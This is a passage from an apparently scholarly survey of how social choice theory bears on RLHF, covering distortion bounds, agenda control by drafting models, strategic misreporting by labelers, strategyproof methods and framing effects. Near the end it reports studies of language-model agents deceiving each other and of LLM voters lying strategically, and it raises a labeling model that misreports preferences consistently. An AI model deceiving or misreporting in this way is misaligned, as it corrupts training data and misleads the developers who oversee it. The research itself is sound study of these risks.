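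A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the best achievable average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied this measure to chatbot training. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each labeler follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring *x* to *y* with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). Here η measures how reliably labelers choose the answer they value more. If they pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1 percent of the time, η is about 4.6.

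With one comparison per labeler, no method can then guarantee a distortion below about 2.3, even with unlimited labelers. The Borda count's distortion is at most 5.5 if the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently and training can move the chatbot any distance from the starting model. In practice, training has to keep the chatbot close to it. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with η if labelers mostly compare answers that the starting model rarely writes.

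Their proof uses three answers. This version sets η to 5 and shows utilities on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Answer | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average utility | Win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 | **19.4** | 3.2% |
| Y | 0 | 100 | 3 | **3.6%** |
| Z | 100 | 0 | 97 | – |

Suppose Z makes up 99 percent of the answers drawn for comparison. X and Y then get their scores almost entirely from contests with Z, which both usually lose. Y gets a slightly higher fitted score because a few people strongly prefer it and it therefore loses to Z slightly less often. If the starting model writes X and Y equally often and practically never writes Z, training favors Y over X. Yet 71 percent of people would prefer X to Y in a direct comparison, and X's average utility is more than six times Y's. In a similar example with η at 10, it is 500 times Y's.

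In a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues dispute the impression that this makes RLHF unreliable. They prove that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers labelers compare and the answers the starting model writes. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, in which the developer limits how high or low a score can be. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to η times *B*, where *B* is an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

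In the example, drawing pairs from the starting model would mean comparing X with Y almost every time. X would win 71 percent of these comparisons and get the higher score. The two papers are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues also attributed the problem to the mismatch and left the matched case open. The later result suggests that their exponential bound is more a warning about careless data collection than an objection to RLHF itself. However, the later result is only a worst-case guarantee, and its constant factor may allow a substantial loss.

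Matching the answers may not be enough if the developer pairs them selectively. Gölz and colleagues also construct a chain of options in which each beats the one before it, while average utility falls towards zero. The chain starts like this when η is 5 and the population consists of three equal groups:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Share who prefer it to the previous option |
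|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | **33.3** | – |
| 2 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 32.5 | 51% |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 70 | 30.5 | 52% |
| 4 | 51 | 29 | 0 | 26.5 | 55% |

With each new option, the group that liked the previous one most loses all its utility, and each of the other groups gains less than half that amount. If labelers compare all six pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options 1, 2, 3, 4, which is also their order by average utility. If labelers compare almost only neighboring options in the chain, the scores rank them 4, 3, 2, 1. With a longer chain, the winner can be arbitrarily bad, so the distortion has no upper limit.

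This is McKelvey's path of majority votes in a different form. The starting model in the proof produces every option equally often, and most options also appear equally often in the comparisons, so the failure comes from which options are paired with each other. A developer could create such a chain of comparisons by accident, by testing each new version of a chatbot only against the last one. The utilities in the proof are contrived, and nobody has shown that real preferences drift this way, but occasionally comparing a new version with much older ones is an easy precaution.

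### When the system writes the options

Oko and colleagues give a reason for the usual practice of having labelers compare answers from the chatbot being trained: it keeps the comparisons close to what the starting model writes. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers loses that protection. But the practice also gives the model a large influence over the agenda, because labelers can't vote for an answer it never writes. The guarantee doesn't ensure that such an answer will be found, since it defines success only relative to chatbots that stay similarly close to the starting model.

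The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, makes this influence easy to see because it also uses an explicit voting rule. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system, which is designed to help a small group write a statement that all its members can endorse on a political question.

Each person first writes an opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. Participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts and holds another simulated election.

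The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The main findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. These results are good evidence that the whole system is useful, but the comparison with human mediators doesn't show how much the Schulze method contributed.

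The Schulze method ranks options using chains of majority wins. A chain from one option to another is as strong as its narrowest win, and one option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than any chain back. The method always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. It is also independent of clones, so drafting a proposal in five versions that everyone ranks together neither helps nor harms it.

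Independence of clones does not protect the result from a new draft that isn't a clone. Suppose that seven people rank three statements:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

If the system drafts only A and B, A wins by 4 to 3. If it also drafts C, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5 to 2. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5, while A's direct win over B has a strength of 4, so B now wins, although nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. No two of these statements are clones, so the rule's guarantee doesn't apply.

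The rule also cannot select a statement that is missing from the list. Repeated drafts can cause such omissions by taking up places in a limited batch. If the drafting model writes a certain kind of compromise only 5 percent of the time, a batch of 16 drafts will omit it 44 percent of the time. Everyone in the group might have preferred that compromise, but their ballots would not show it.

The prediction step is another filter, because a draft can lose before anyone sees it if the second model wrongly predicts that people will dislike it. Errors in the two models could also reinforce each other, for example if both favor the moderate, polished style that is common in their training data. A more accurate voting rule can't correct these errors, since it only counts the rankings it receives.

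The criticism round gives some agenda power back to the participants, who can point out what a statement leaves out. Tessler and colleagues also found that successful statements included minority views while respecting the majority, which is evidence against the worry that the system just writes for the largest faction. A human mediator also has the power to write the options, but mediators' habits vary, while a single drafting model would bring the same habits to every group that uses it. Letting participants add their own statements to the final vote would further limit the model's power, because the group could then choose something the model had failed to write.

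## Labelers who misreport their preferences

Labelers decide what preferences to report, though they rarely choose which answers they compare. *Strategic misreporting* means stating a preference one does not hold in order to get a result one prefers. It differs from error, which is unintentional, and from sabotage, which is meant to damage the system. A strategic labeler wants the chatbot to be good by their own standards, and would answer honestly if that worked best.

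Random errors do less harm than sabotage or strategic misreporting. If every labeler presses the wrong button with probability *e*, the share who prefer one answer to another changes from *P* to e + (1 − 2e)P, and the answers keep their Borda order as long as *e* is below one half. Researchers who study sabotage usually assume that an attacker controls a small share of the labels, and they try to limit the damage those labels can do. Strategic labelers respond to the voting rule, so a developer can look for a rule under which no labeler can gain by lying, which social choice theorists call *strategyproof*.

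### A lie about two other answers

Suppose that five labelers rank three answers, and that two of them lie:

| Labelers | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, C, A |

With honest ballots, the Borda count gives A 8 points, B 7 and C 0. When B's two supporters rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

The liars truthfully report that they prefer B, their favorite, to both A and C. They lie only about which of A and C they prefer. Their answers form a consistent ranking, so a developer who checks for contradictions will find none.

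The reported ballots match those in the red, green and blue example, with B as red, C as green and A as blue. In Maskin's defense of the Borda count, a third option ranked between two others is a sign of a strong preference between those two. The liars fake a strong preference for B over A by ranking C between them.

The same lie works on a reward model. It cuts A's probability after training from 98 percent to 5 percent if labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the starting model writes the three answers equally often, and β is 10.

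The number of liars needed depends on how many weak answers are on the list. Let a share *p* of labelers prefer A to B, and let everyone rank *k* other answers below both. Some of B's supporters, a share *s* of all labelers, falsely claim that each of those *k* answers is better than A. B overtakes A when

$$s > \frac{2p-1}{k}$$

| Majority for A over B | Liars needed with 1 weak answer | With 3 | With 9 |
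|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 75% | Impossible | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | 8.9% |

"Impossible" means that B has too few supporters. Weak answers help labelers who lie, much as copies helped a manipulator earlier. But these lies are fairly easy to catch, because someone who claims that an obviously bad answer beats A would fail a simple attention check, in which the developer includes pairs with a clear right answer. The lie is harder to catch when all the answers are decent and labelers differ in taste.

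If both sides lie, everyone can end up worse off. With a fourth answer, D, that all five labelers like least, honest ballots give A 13 points and B 12. If each side instead ranks the other's favorite last, three labelers submit A, C, D, B and two submit B, C, D, A. C then wins with 10 points to A's 9, although all five labelers prefer both A and B to C.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers

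The Borda count is not unusual in rewarding lies. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule satisfying a few mild premises sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport. RLHF meets some of these premises but not all of them:

| Premise | Is it true of RLHF? |
|---|---|
| At least three options can win | Yes, because a prompt has many possible answers |
| No single voter always decides the result | Yes, unless one labeler supplies all the labels |
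| Voters may hold any ranking | Uncertain, because tastes may follow a simple pattern |
| The rule picks one winner without using chance | Only approximately, because a chatbot picks answers at random |
| Every voter submits a full ballot | No, because each labeler judges only some pairs |

Randomness only partly solves this problem. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or chooses between two options fixed in advance.

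Restricting the possible rankings helps more. If answers lie on a line from blunt to tactful, as in the earlier case without cycles, a rule that picks the median of the labelers' ideal points is strategyproof. A labeler who wants a blunter answer than the median gains nothing by claiming to want an even blunter one, because the median doesn't move. Claiming to want a very tactful answer could only move the median further from what the labeler wants.

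Incomplete ballots reduce a labeler's opportunities to lie but do not remove them. In the five-labeler example, each liar misreports on a single pair.

*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) points out that the theorem also doesn't show how often a lie would benefit the labeler or how hard it is to find one that does. A rule could satisfy the theorem's premises and still be difficult to exploit.

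### How hard it is to find a useful lie

One possible protection is that a successful manipulation can be hard to compute. In 2011, Betzler and colleagues and Davies and colleagues independently proved that manipulating a Borda count is NP-hard for a coalition, even one of only two voters.

The result does little to protect chatbot training, because it concerns the hardest cases as the list of options grows. Five answers have only 120 possible rankings, so two dishonest labelers have at most 14,400 combinations to try. They can also settle for less than the best possible lie and vote against B's main rival whenever it is paired with a weak answer, which requires no computation.

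Holliday and colleagues tested how well a voter can do with partial information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote in simulated committees of 5 to 21 members, with three to six options. Each network received one voter's utilities and a summary of the other voters' preferences, such as the number of first places for each option or the majority margin for each pair. It output a ranking as that voter's ballot.

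Networks learned to manipulate the Borda count to their advantage from such summaries, which contain the kind of information found in an opinion poll. They had much less success against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, even though a voter who knew every ballot could often manipulate that rule too.

Holliday and colleagues studied small committees because one voter almost never changes the result of an election with thousands of voters. That is less reassuring for RLHF, where every label moves the scores a little and training magnifies small gaps. Suppose three answers are evenly matched, and one labeler, who prefers B to A and A to C, supplies 1 percent of the labels on each pair. If this labeler falsely picks C over A, A's score falls by about 0.013 points and C's rises by the same amount. When β is 50 and the starting model writes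 all three answers equally often, training produces these probabilities:

| Answer | If the labeler is honest | If the labeler lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 15% |
| B | 33% | 29% |
| C | 33% | **56%** |

One labeler in a hundred has changed the result considerably, but the change hurts them because it favors C, the answer they like least. The same lie worked in the five-labeler example because C had too little support to benefit from it.

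A labeler therefore has to know which answer is the main rival to their favorite and which answers are harmless. It also helps to know how the developer combines the labels and how strongly the scores affect the chatbot. Someone who sees two answers at a time and never sees totals has little of this information. Visitors to a public leaderboard have much more, which makes vote rigging there easier to plan.

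### One labeler against ten

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model misreporting in more detail. Each labeler values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between labelers. The developer gives each labeler a fixed set of comparisons, which they answer with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A strategic labeler, who cares about how the finished system behaves, picks false weights and answers every comparison as if those weights were real.

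The developer in this model knows who supplied each label. One existing method fits separate weights for each labeler, adds them up and picks the answer with the highest total. A case with two labelers shows how this can go wrong. Call the two features accuracy and warmth, and suppose that labeler 1 cares only about accuracy and labeler 2 only about warmth:

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with honest weights | Total after labeler 1 lies |
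|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50 | 50 | **100** | 50 |
| *b* | 75 | 0 | 75 | **75** |

Labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as labeler 2 likes it, so the two weights on warmth cancel. The developer then picks *b*, and labeler 1 gets 75 points of utility instead of 50. A labeler can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler, by pretending to be worse off than they are.

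Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can destroy nearly all of the group's welfare. In an example adapted from their construction, ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humor, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about exclamation marks.

| Answer | Accuracy | Humor | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 99 | 0 | 0 |
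| *b* | 0 | 1 | 100 |

With honest weights, *a* wins by 99 points to 1. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about exclamation marks, with a weight of 1, *b* gets 100 points and wins. The group's total utility falls from 99 to 1, and the liar gains one point.

The damage depends on the ten honest labelers having mild preferences. The developer allows everyone a weight of up to 1, and only the eleventh labeler uses the full allowance. If the others also had weights of 1, *a* would win by 990 points to 100.

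The lie also works only if each labeler's preferences are fitted separately. Ordinary RLHF pools the labels. Ten labelers would almost always choose *a* over *b* and one would choose *b*, so *a* would easily win. The example is therefore mainly a warning about methods that estimate how strongly each individual feels. Such methods could help minorities with strong preferences, like the students who need the Pell Grant, but they also reward people who fake strong preferences.

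### What strategyproofness can cost

A strategyproof method would remove labelers' incentive to misreport. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labelers and no restriction on their preferences, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, no matter how much data it has.

The proof treats chatbot training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice has a total utility of 9.9. But a strategyproof method has to either follow a single labeler, perhaps one drawn at random, or choose between two answers fixed in advance. Following one labeler gives a total of about 1, and two answers fixed in advance are unlikely to include the shared choice if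 there are many possible answers.

If everyone were honest, the Borda count would pick the shared choice, which comes second on every ballot. So a rule that voters can manipulate may give them a far better outcome than a strategyproof one, provided that few of them try to manipulate it. How much welfare a strategyproof method loses in practice has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the bound.

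### Taking medians instead of adding

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem. Their method also fits separate weights for each labeler, but takes the median weight on each feature instead of the sum. To allow for uncertainty in the fitted weights, it then chooses the behavior with the best worst-case score.

Suppose five labelers' weights on formality are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favor a formal chatbot. If the first labeler reports −20 instead of −2, the average drops to −3, but the median is still 1. This labeler could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would raise it. In the example with eleven labelers, the median weight on exclamation marks stays at zero, so *a* wins despite the lie.

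The method would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from comparisons, and estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{welfare loss} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

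*d* is the number of features, *n* the number of comparisons per labeler and *k* the number of labelers. The coefficients κ and κ\* are large when the comparisons cover the relevant behavior poorly. For κ, the relevant behavior includes anything a lie could produce as well as the best behavior.

To halve the bound on the gain from lying, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons. If the number of labelers doubles, each must also make four times as many comparisons to keep the last term constant, so the developer needs eight times as many in total.

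The restriction is that the system must be able to set every feature independently. If brevity and thoroughness are features, a chatbot must be able to maximize both at once. Each feature then becomes a separate question of whether to have more or less of it, and the sign of the median gives the answer. Real features often conflict, and the method can then fail. Take three labelers who have only answers *a* and *b* to choose from:

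| Labeler | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so *a* wins by 45 points to 37.5. Labeler 1 prefers *b*, valuing it at 75 and *a* at 70. If they report no interest in warmth, its median weight falls to zero and *b* wins by 37.5 to 25.

The proof of the welfare guarantee also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of labelers grows. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but it can fail when they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, 80 percent of users value the information 1 point less than essay tips, and 20 percent value it 14 points more. The average user gains 2 points from it, but the median user loses 1, however many people the developer asks. The median protects the system from liars by ignoring extreme reports, including those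 from people who honestly feel strongly.

### When honest labels are the best strategy

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when labelers can change only which of two answers they pick.

The result assumes that the finished system chooses between two options at a time, and that the pairs have the same distribution as in training. The system makes each choice at random, with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. It then gives every person the same expected utility as a system that picks a random labeler for each pair and follows that labeler's choice. If a system follows a labeler's choice, a false label can only replace the option that labeler prefers with the other one.

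The five-labeler example shows why this is compatible with the earlier results. After B's supporters lie, the fitted model picks B over A 58 percent of the time instead of 40. But it also picks C over A 22 percent of the time and C over B 18 percent, when before it never picked C. Suppose that B is worth 2 to the liars, A is worth 1 and C nothing. Whether the lie pays depends on how the developer uses the scores:

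| Use of the scores | Liars' average utility if honest | If they lie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose within pairs, by fitted probabilities | **1.47** | 1.33 |
| Train a chatbot to write one of the three answers, β = 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Train a chatbot to write one of the three answers, β = 10 | 1.02 | **1.95** |

For a system that chooses within pairs, the damage in the contests with C outweighs the gain in the contest between A and B. But when strong training makes a chatbot give its highest-scoring answer almost every time, the contests with C no longer matter. The guarantee therefore suits systems that choose between two given options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. It offers much less protection to developers who train chatbots hard against the reward model.

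Labelers also benefit from lying in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues if they can misreport how strongly they feel. Someone who slightly prefers B to A might honestly pick B in 60 percent of similar comparisons. By picking it every time, they pull the model further towards B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the more labelers exaggerate their true preferences, the more they benefit. The incentive fades if labelers are already decisive, because they have little room to exaggerate.

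They describe their result as complementary to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose labelers can misreport intensity as well as direction. This is only part of the explanation, because the lie in the five-labeler example changes only the direction of a choice and still benefits the labeler when training is strong. The other important difference is that Kleine Buening and colleagues study systems that pick the best-scoring behavior overall rather than choosing within pairs.

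Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses on real preferences, using data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. A rule equivalent to picking one person at random and following their preferences lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, and for a group that size the worst-case bound would allow a loss of more than 99.9 percent. The calculation assumes that people reported their preferences honestly in these datasets and that a weighted sum of features describes those preferences well.

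### Paying for honest labels

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without changing how the developer combines preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two main approaches. One adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. In the example with accuracy and warmth, labeler 1's lie reduces labeler 2's utility from 50 to 0, so labeler 1 would owe 50. If a point of utility is worth one unit of money, lying leaves labeler 1 with 25 points after the payment, while honesty gives 50 and requires no payment.

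Payment rules could suit a few companies that train a shared model and each want it to serve their own customers. They suit ordinary labelers less well, because labelers expect the developer to pay them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment rules often impractical, which is one reason they look for a method without them.

The other approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version rewards agreement. The Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict what others will say, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Such schemes can encourage honest effort even when no answer is objectively right. But a bonus for agreement could lead a labeler with unusual tastes to hide them, which is harmful if the developer wants to learn about disagreement. Any bonus must also be worth more to the labeler than the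 change they could make to the chatbot by lying.

Hao and Duan, whose work Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss, adjust labelers' influence instead of their pay, giving more weight over time to those who prove more accurate. This requires a standard of accuracy, which exists for factual questions but not for matters of taste.

### Evidence from people and language models

There is little evidence that labelers misreport their preferences strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to do so from the link between reward models and the Borda count, and the work on strategyproof training derives it in formal models. These papers contain no observations of labelers acting on it. Such misreporting would be difficult to detect from the labels alone, because a labeler who lies about a preference gives the same labels as one who sincerely holds an unusual preference.

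Many paid labelers probably have little reason to lie, since they may never use the chatbot they help train. People affected by a system's decisions have more reason to. At 412 Food Rescue, organizations that receive donations helped train the models that rank recipients, so a false answer could have brought them more food. Lee and colleagues' results don't show that any of them tried this.

Language models are easier to test because a researcher can assign them preferences and compare these with their votes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 elections under five voting rules. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The language model sees its assigned ranking, the other four ballots and the voting rule, and submits a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to determine whether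 lying could get the model a result higher in its assigned ranking, and in half the elections it could.

The prompts vary too. Some ask the model to vote honestly or remind it that honesty matters, while others ask it to get the best result it can. Comparing the two kinds would help separate a model's willingness to lie from its ability to find a lie that works. But the paper contains no results from language models, despite its title, and reports finding no peer-reviewed measurements for this task.

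In elections where a profitable lie exists, a voter who submits a random ballot improves the result 13 percent of the time under Borda and 30 percent under instant runoff. Yet the neural networks in Holliday and colleagues' experiments learned to manipulate Borda much more easily than instant runoff. The likely explanation is that the few ballots that help under Borda follow a simple pattern, which is to rank the strongest rival last.

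Trying every ballot also avoids a problem that An and Du describe in systems that learn their own decision rules. Researchers often measure the incentive to lie by *regret*, the most a participant could gain by changing their report while everyone else's stays the same. For complex systems, they estimate regret by searching for lies that benefit the participant. If the search is weak, the system can look almost strategyproof in tests and then be manipulated by someone who searches harder. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues can try every ballot only because their elections are tiny.

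Some related evidence suggests that language-model agents deceive without being instructed to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated world where they gathered resources and exchanged messages. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy, but the agents deceived one another in 19 to 29 percent of messages, most often when their goals were fully aligned. Since agents with aligned goals should have the least to gain from deceiving each other, these rates are a poor guide to how often such agents would vote falsely to gain an advantage.

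Misreporting matters more as language models take over labeling. Human labelers would have to coordinate to form a coalition, but a developer may use one model to label an entire dataset. If that model misreported in a consistent way, there would be no other labelers to outvote it.

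## How the question is put

A model that labels a whole dataset could also shift the result while reporting its preferences honestly, if the wording of its instructions affected those preferences. A *framing effect* is a change in sincere ballots caused by how the question is presented, including its wording, the order of the answers and the other options on the screen. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate.

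### Why no voting axiom rules it out

A voting rule turns ballots into a result, and the axioms of social choice theory compare the results for different sets of ballots. Framing affects how people fill in their ballots, before the rule is applied. Arrow's independence axiom, for example, no longer applies to a pair of options once a new wording changes how some voters rank them. A rule can therefore satisfy the axiom even when whoever words the question decides the winner.

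Strategyproofness doesn't help either, because it compares a voter's true ranking with a false one, which assumes that there is one true ranking. The five labelers' weights on formality were −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and a labeler who lies barely changes the median of 1. But if the instructions ask everyone to imagine a worried reader, and this lowers each weight by 1.5, the median falls to −0.5 and the chatbot becomes informal.

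A larger electorate does not correct errors caused by the wording of a question. Suppose that 55 percent of labelers prefer A to B. Random errors would leave A ahead. But if the wording leads a tenth of A's supporters to choose B, A gets 49.5 percent and loses, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could also shift many labelers' judgments in the same direction. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data.

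### Changing what voters attend to

The political scientist William Riker studied politicians who win without changing anyone's opinion on the question. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he called their skill *heresthetic*. One of his examples is Senator Warren Magnuson, who in 1970 opposed a plan to ship nerve gas through the northwestern United States. Most senators came from other states and had little reason to care about the route. Magnuson argued that the shipment bypassed the Senate's role in treaties, which many senators cared about, and he won the vote.

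Labeling instructions can work like Magnuson's speech. Suppose that labelers compare two answers to a question about picking locks:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 8 | 3 |
| Cautious outline | 4 | 8 |

Each labeler divides their attention between the two criteria and prefers the full instructions if more than five ninths of it (about 56 percent) goes to helpfulness. If five labelers give helpfulness 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, the cautious outline wins by three votes to two. If the labeling guidelines stress helpfulness and raise each figure by ten points, the full instructions win by three votes to two, although all five labelers still agree about how helpful and how harmless each answer is.

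Real instructions differ in how much they try to direct attention. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, compares two influential projects. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote labeling instructions, answered labelers' questions about hard cases in a chat room, and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When they screened applicants, agreeing with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time counted against a candidate. Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Each worker then has to guess which standard to apply, so leaving the words open does not make the question neutral. Coyne thinks such vague instructions may partly explain why labelers often disagree.

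Stressing helpfulness is not manipulation when the developer presents the result as an answer to the question asked, because a developer has to ask about something, and "Which answer is more helpful?" is a different question from "Which answer is safer?" Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers, which help show when steering them becomes a problem. If labelers merely extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, the designers are supposed to steer them. If labelers supply independent evidence, or have authority because they represent the public, steering them undermines the reason for asking them. Coyne warns that a company might claim public authority for a system while keeping control through the instructions, and so appear to shift responsibility for harm onto the labelers.

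### Steering ballots on purpose

Researchers usually struggle to tell whether a new wording has changed people's values or only their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching participants the values in advance. In their game, a delivery vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then compared short stretches of driving.

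Such comparisons allow two reasonable standards. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal. The first vehicle has the better score so far, −1 against −3. But it now needs six more moves than the second to finish, so the second has made better decisions. A reward-learning algorithm has to assume that people use one standard or the other, and it can learn the wrong values if they don't. The researchers tried to make people's answers fit the assumption:

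| Intervention | People per condition | Shift towards the intended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Significant for both standards |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant for both |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Significant for points so far only |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small, and significant for points so far only |

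In the first experiment, nobody told participants to use the displayed numbers. In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a further test, the researchers added chance to the game and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This moved answers significantly towards a standard other than the one the researchers intended.

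The results are good evidence that a designer who controls the display or the training can steer ballots while the underlying values stay fixed. The evidence about wording is weaker because there were only nine or ten people per question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use these methods to make reward models more accurate, and in most cases the algorithm learned better values from the steered answers. But they could check this only because they had set the values themselves. With real labelers, a developer would see the answers become more orderly without knowing whether they reflected the labelers' values more faithfully.

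In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they considered desirable. This is close to strategic misreporting, but it is prompted by a sentence about how the answers will be used. Someone who answers differently after reading that sentence may be lying about a preference, or may honestly have understood the task differently.

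### How firm are labelers' preferences?

Framing can influence answers more when people have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of unsettled views in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated chatbot answers or prompts on a 100-point scale. They identified pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 percent of these pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 percent were.

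Some of the inconsistencies are between ratings of identical text. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, probably because it contained little to have a preference about. Others look more like framing effects. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, and in 16.7 percent of cases a person's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. With only three pairs, though, the 16.7 percent figure depends heavily on those particular prompts, and the raters may not have found the versions as similar as the researchers did.

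In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, which suggests that the inconsistency was not random noise that would mostly average out. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

This figure measures how much the verdicts depend on who counts as a reliable voter, not which verdicts are correct. Dropping people at random would also flip some close votes. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look perfectly consistent, so the measure may favor strict raters over careful ones. A developer who filters raters this way removes lenient opinions along with noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. They found that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that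 demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so screening out a few bad workers would not solve the problem.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well labelers remember their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, they saw an answer labeled as their selection and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants did not object to 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant compared answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the one they had rejected, which confuses Lucifer with a planet.

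The 91 percent figure overstates how many people were fooled. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people described the trick afterwards even though they hadn't objected to any swap. Some justifications fit the original choice better than the answer on the screen. The swap came after the vote, so it did not change any recorded preference. The study suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are weak, which makes framing effects plausible, but it doesn't measure how many votes a different wording would change.

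Wu also trained two small reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong for one model, and when 33 percent were wrong for the other. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point when 10 percent of labels were wrong. This is to be expected, because random errors don't change which answer is ahead. A developer could largely undo the damage by training the chatbot harder against the smaller gaps.

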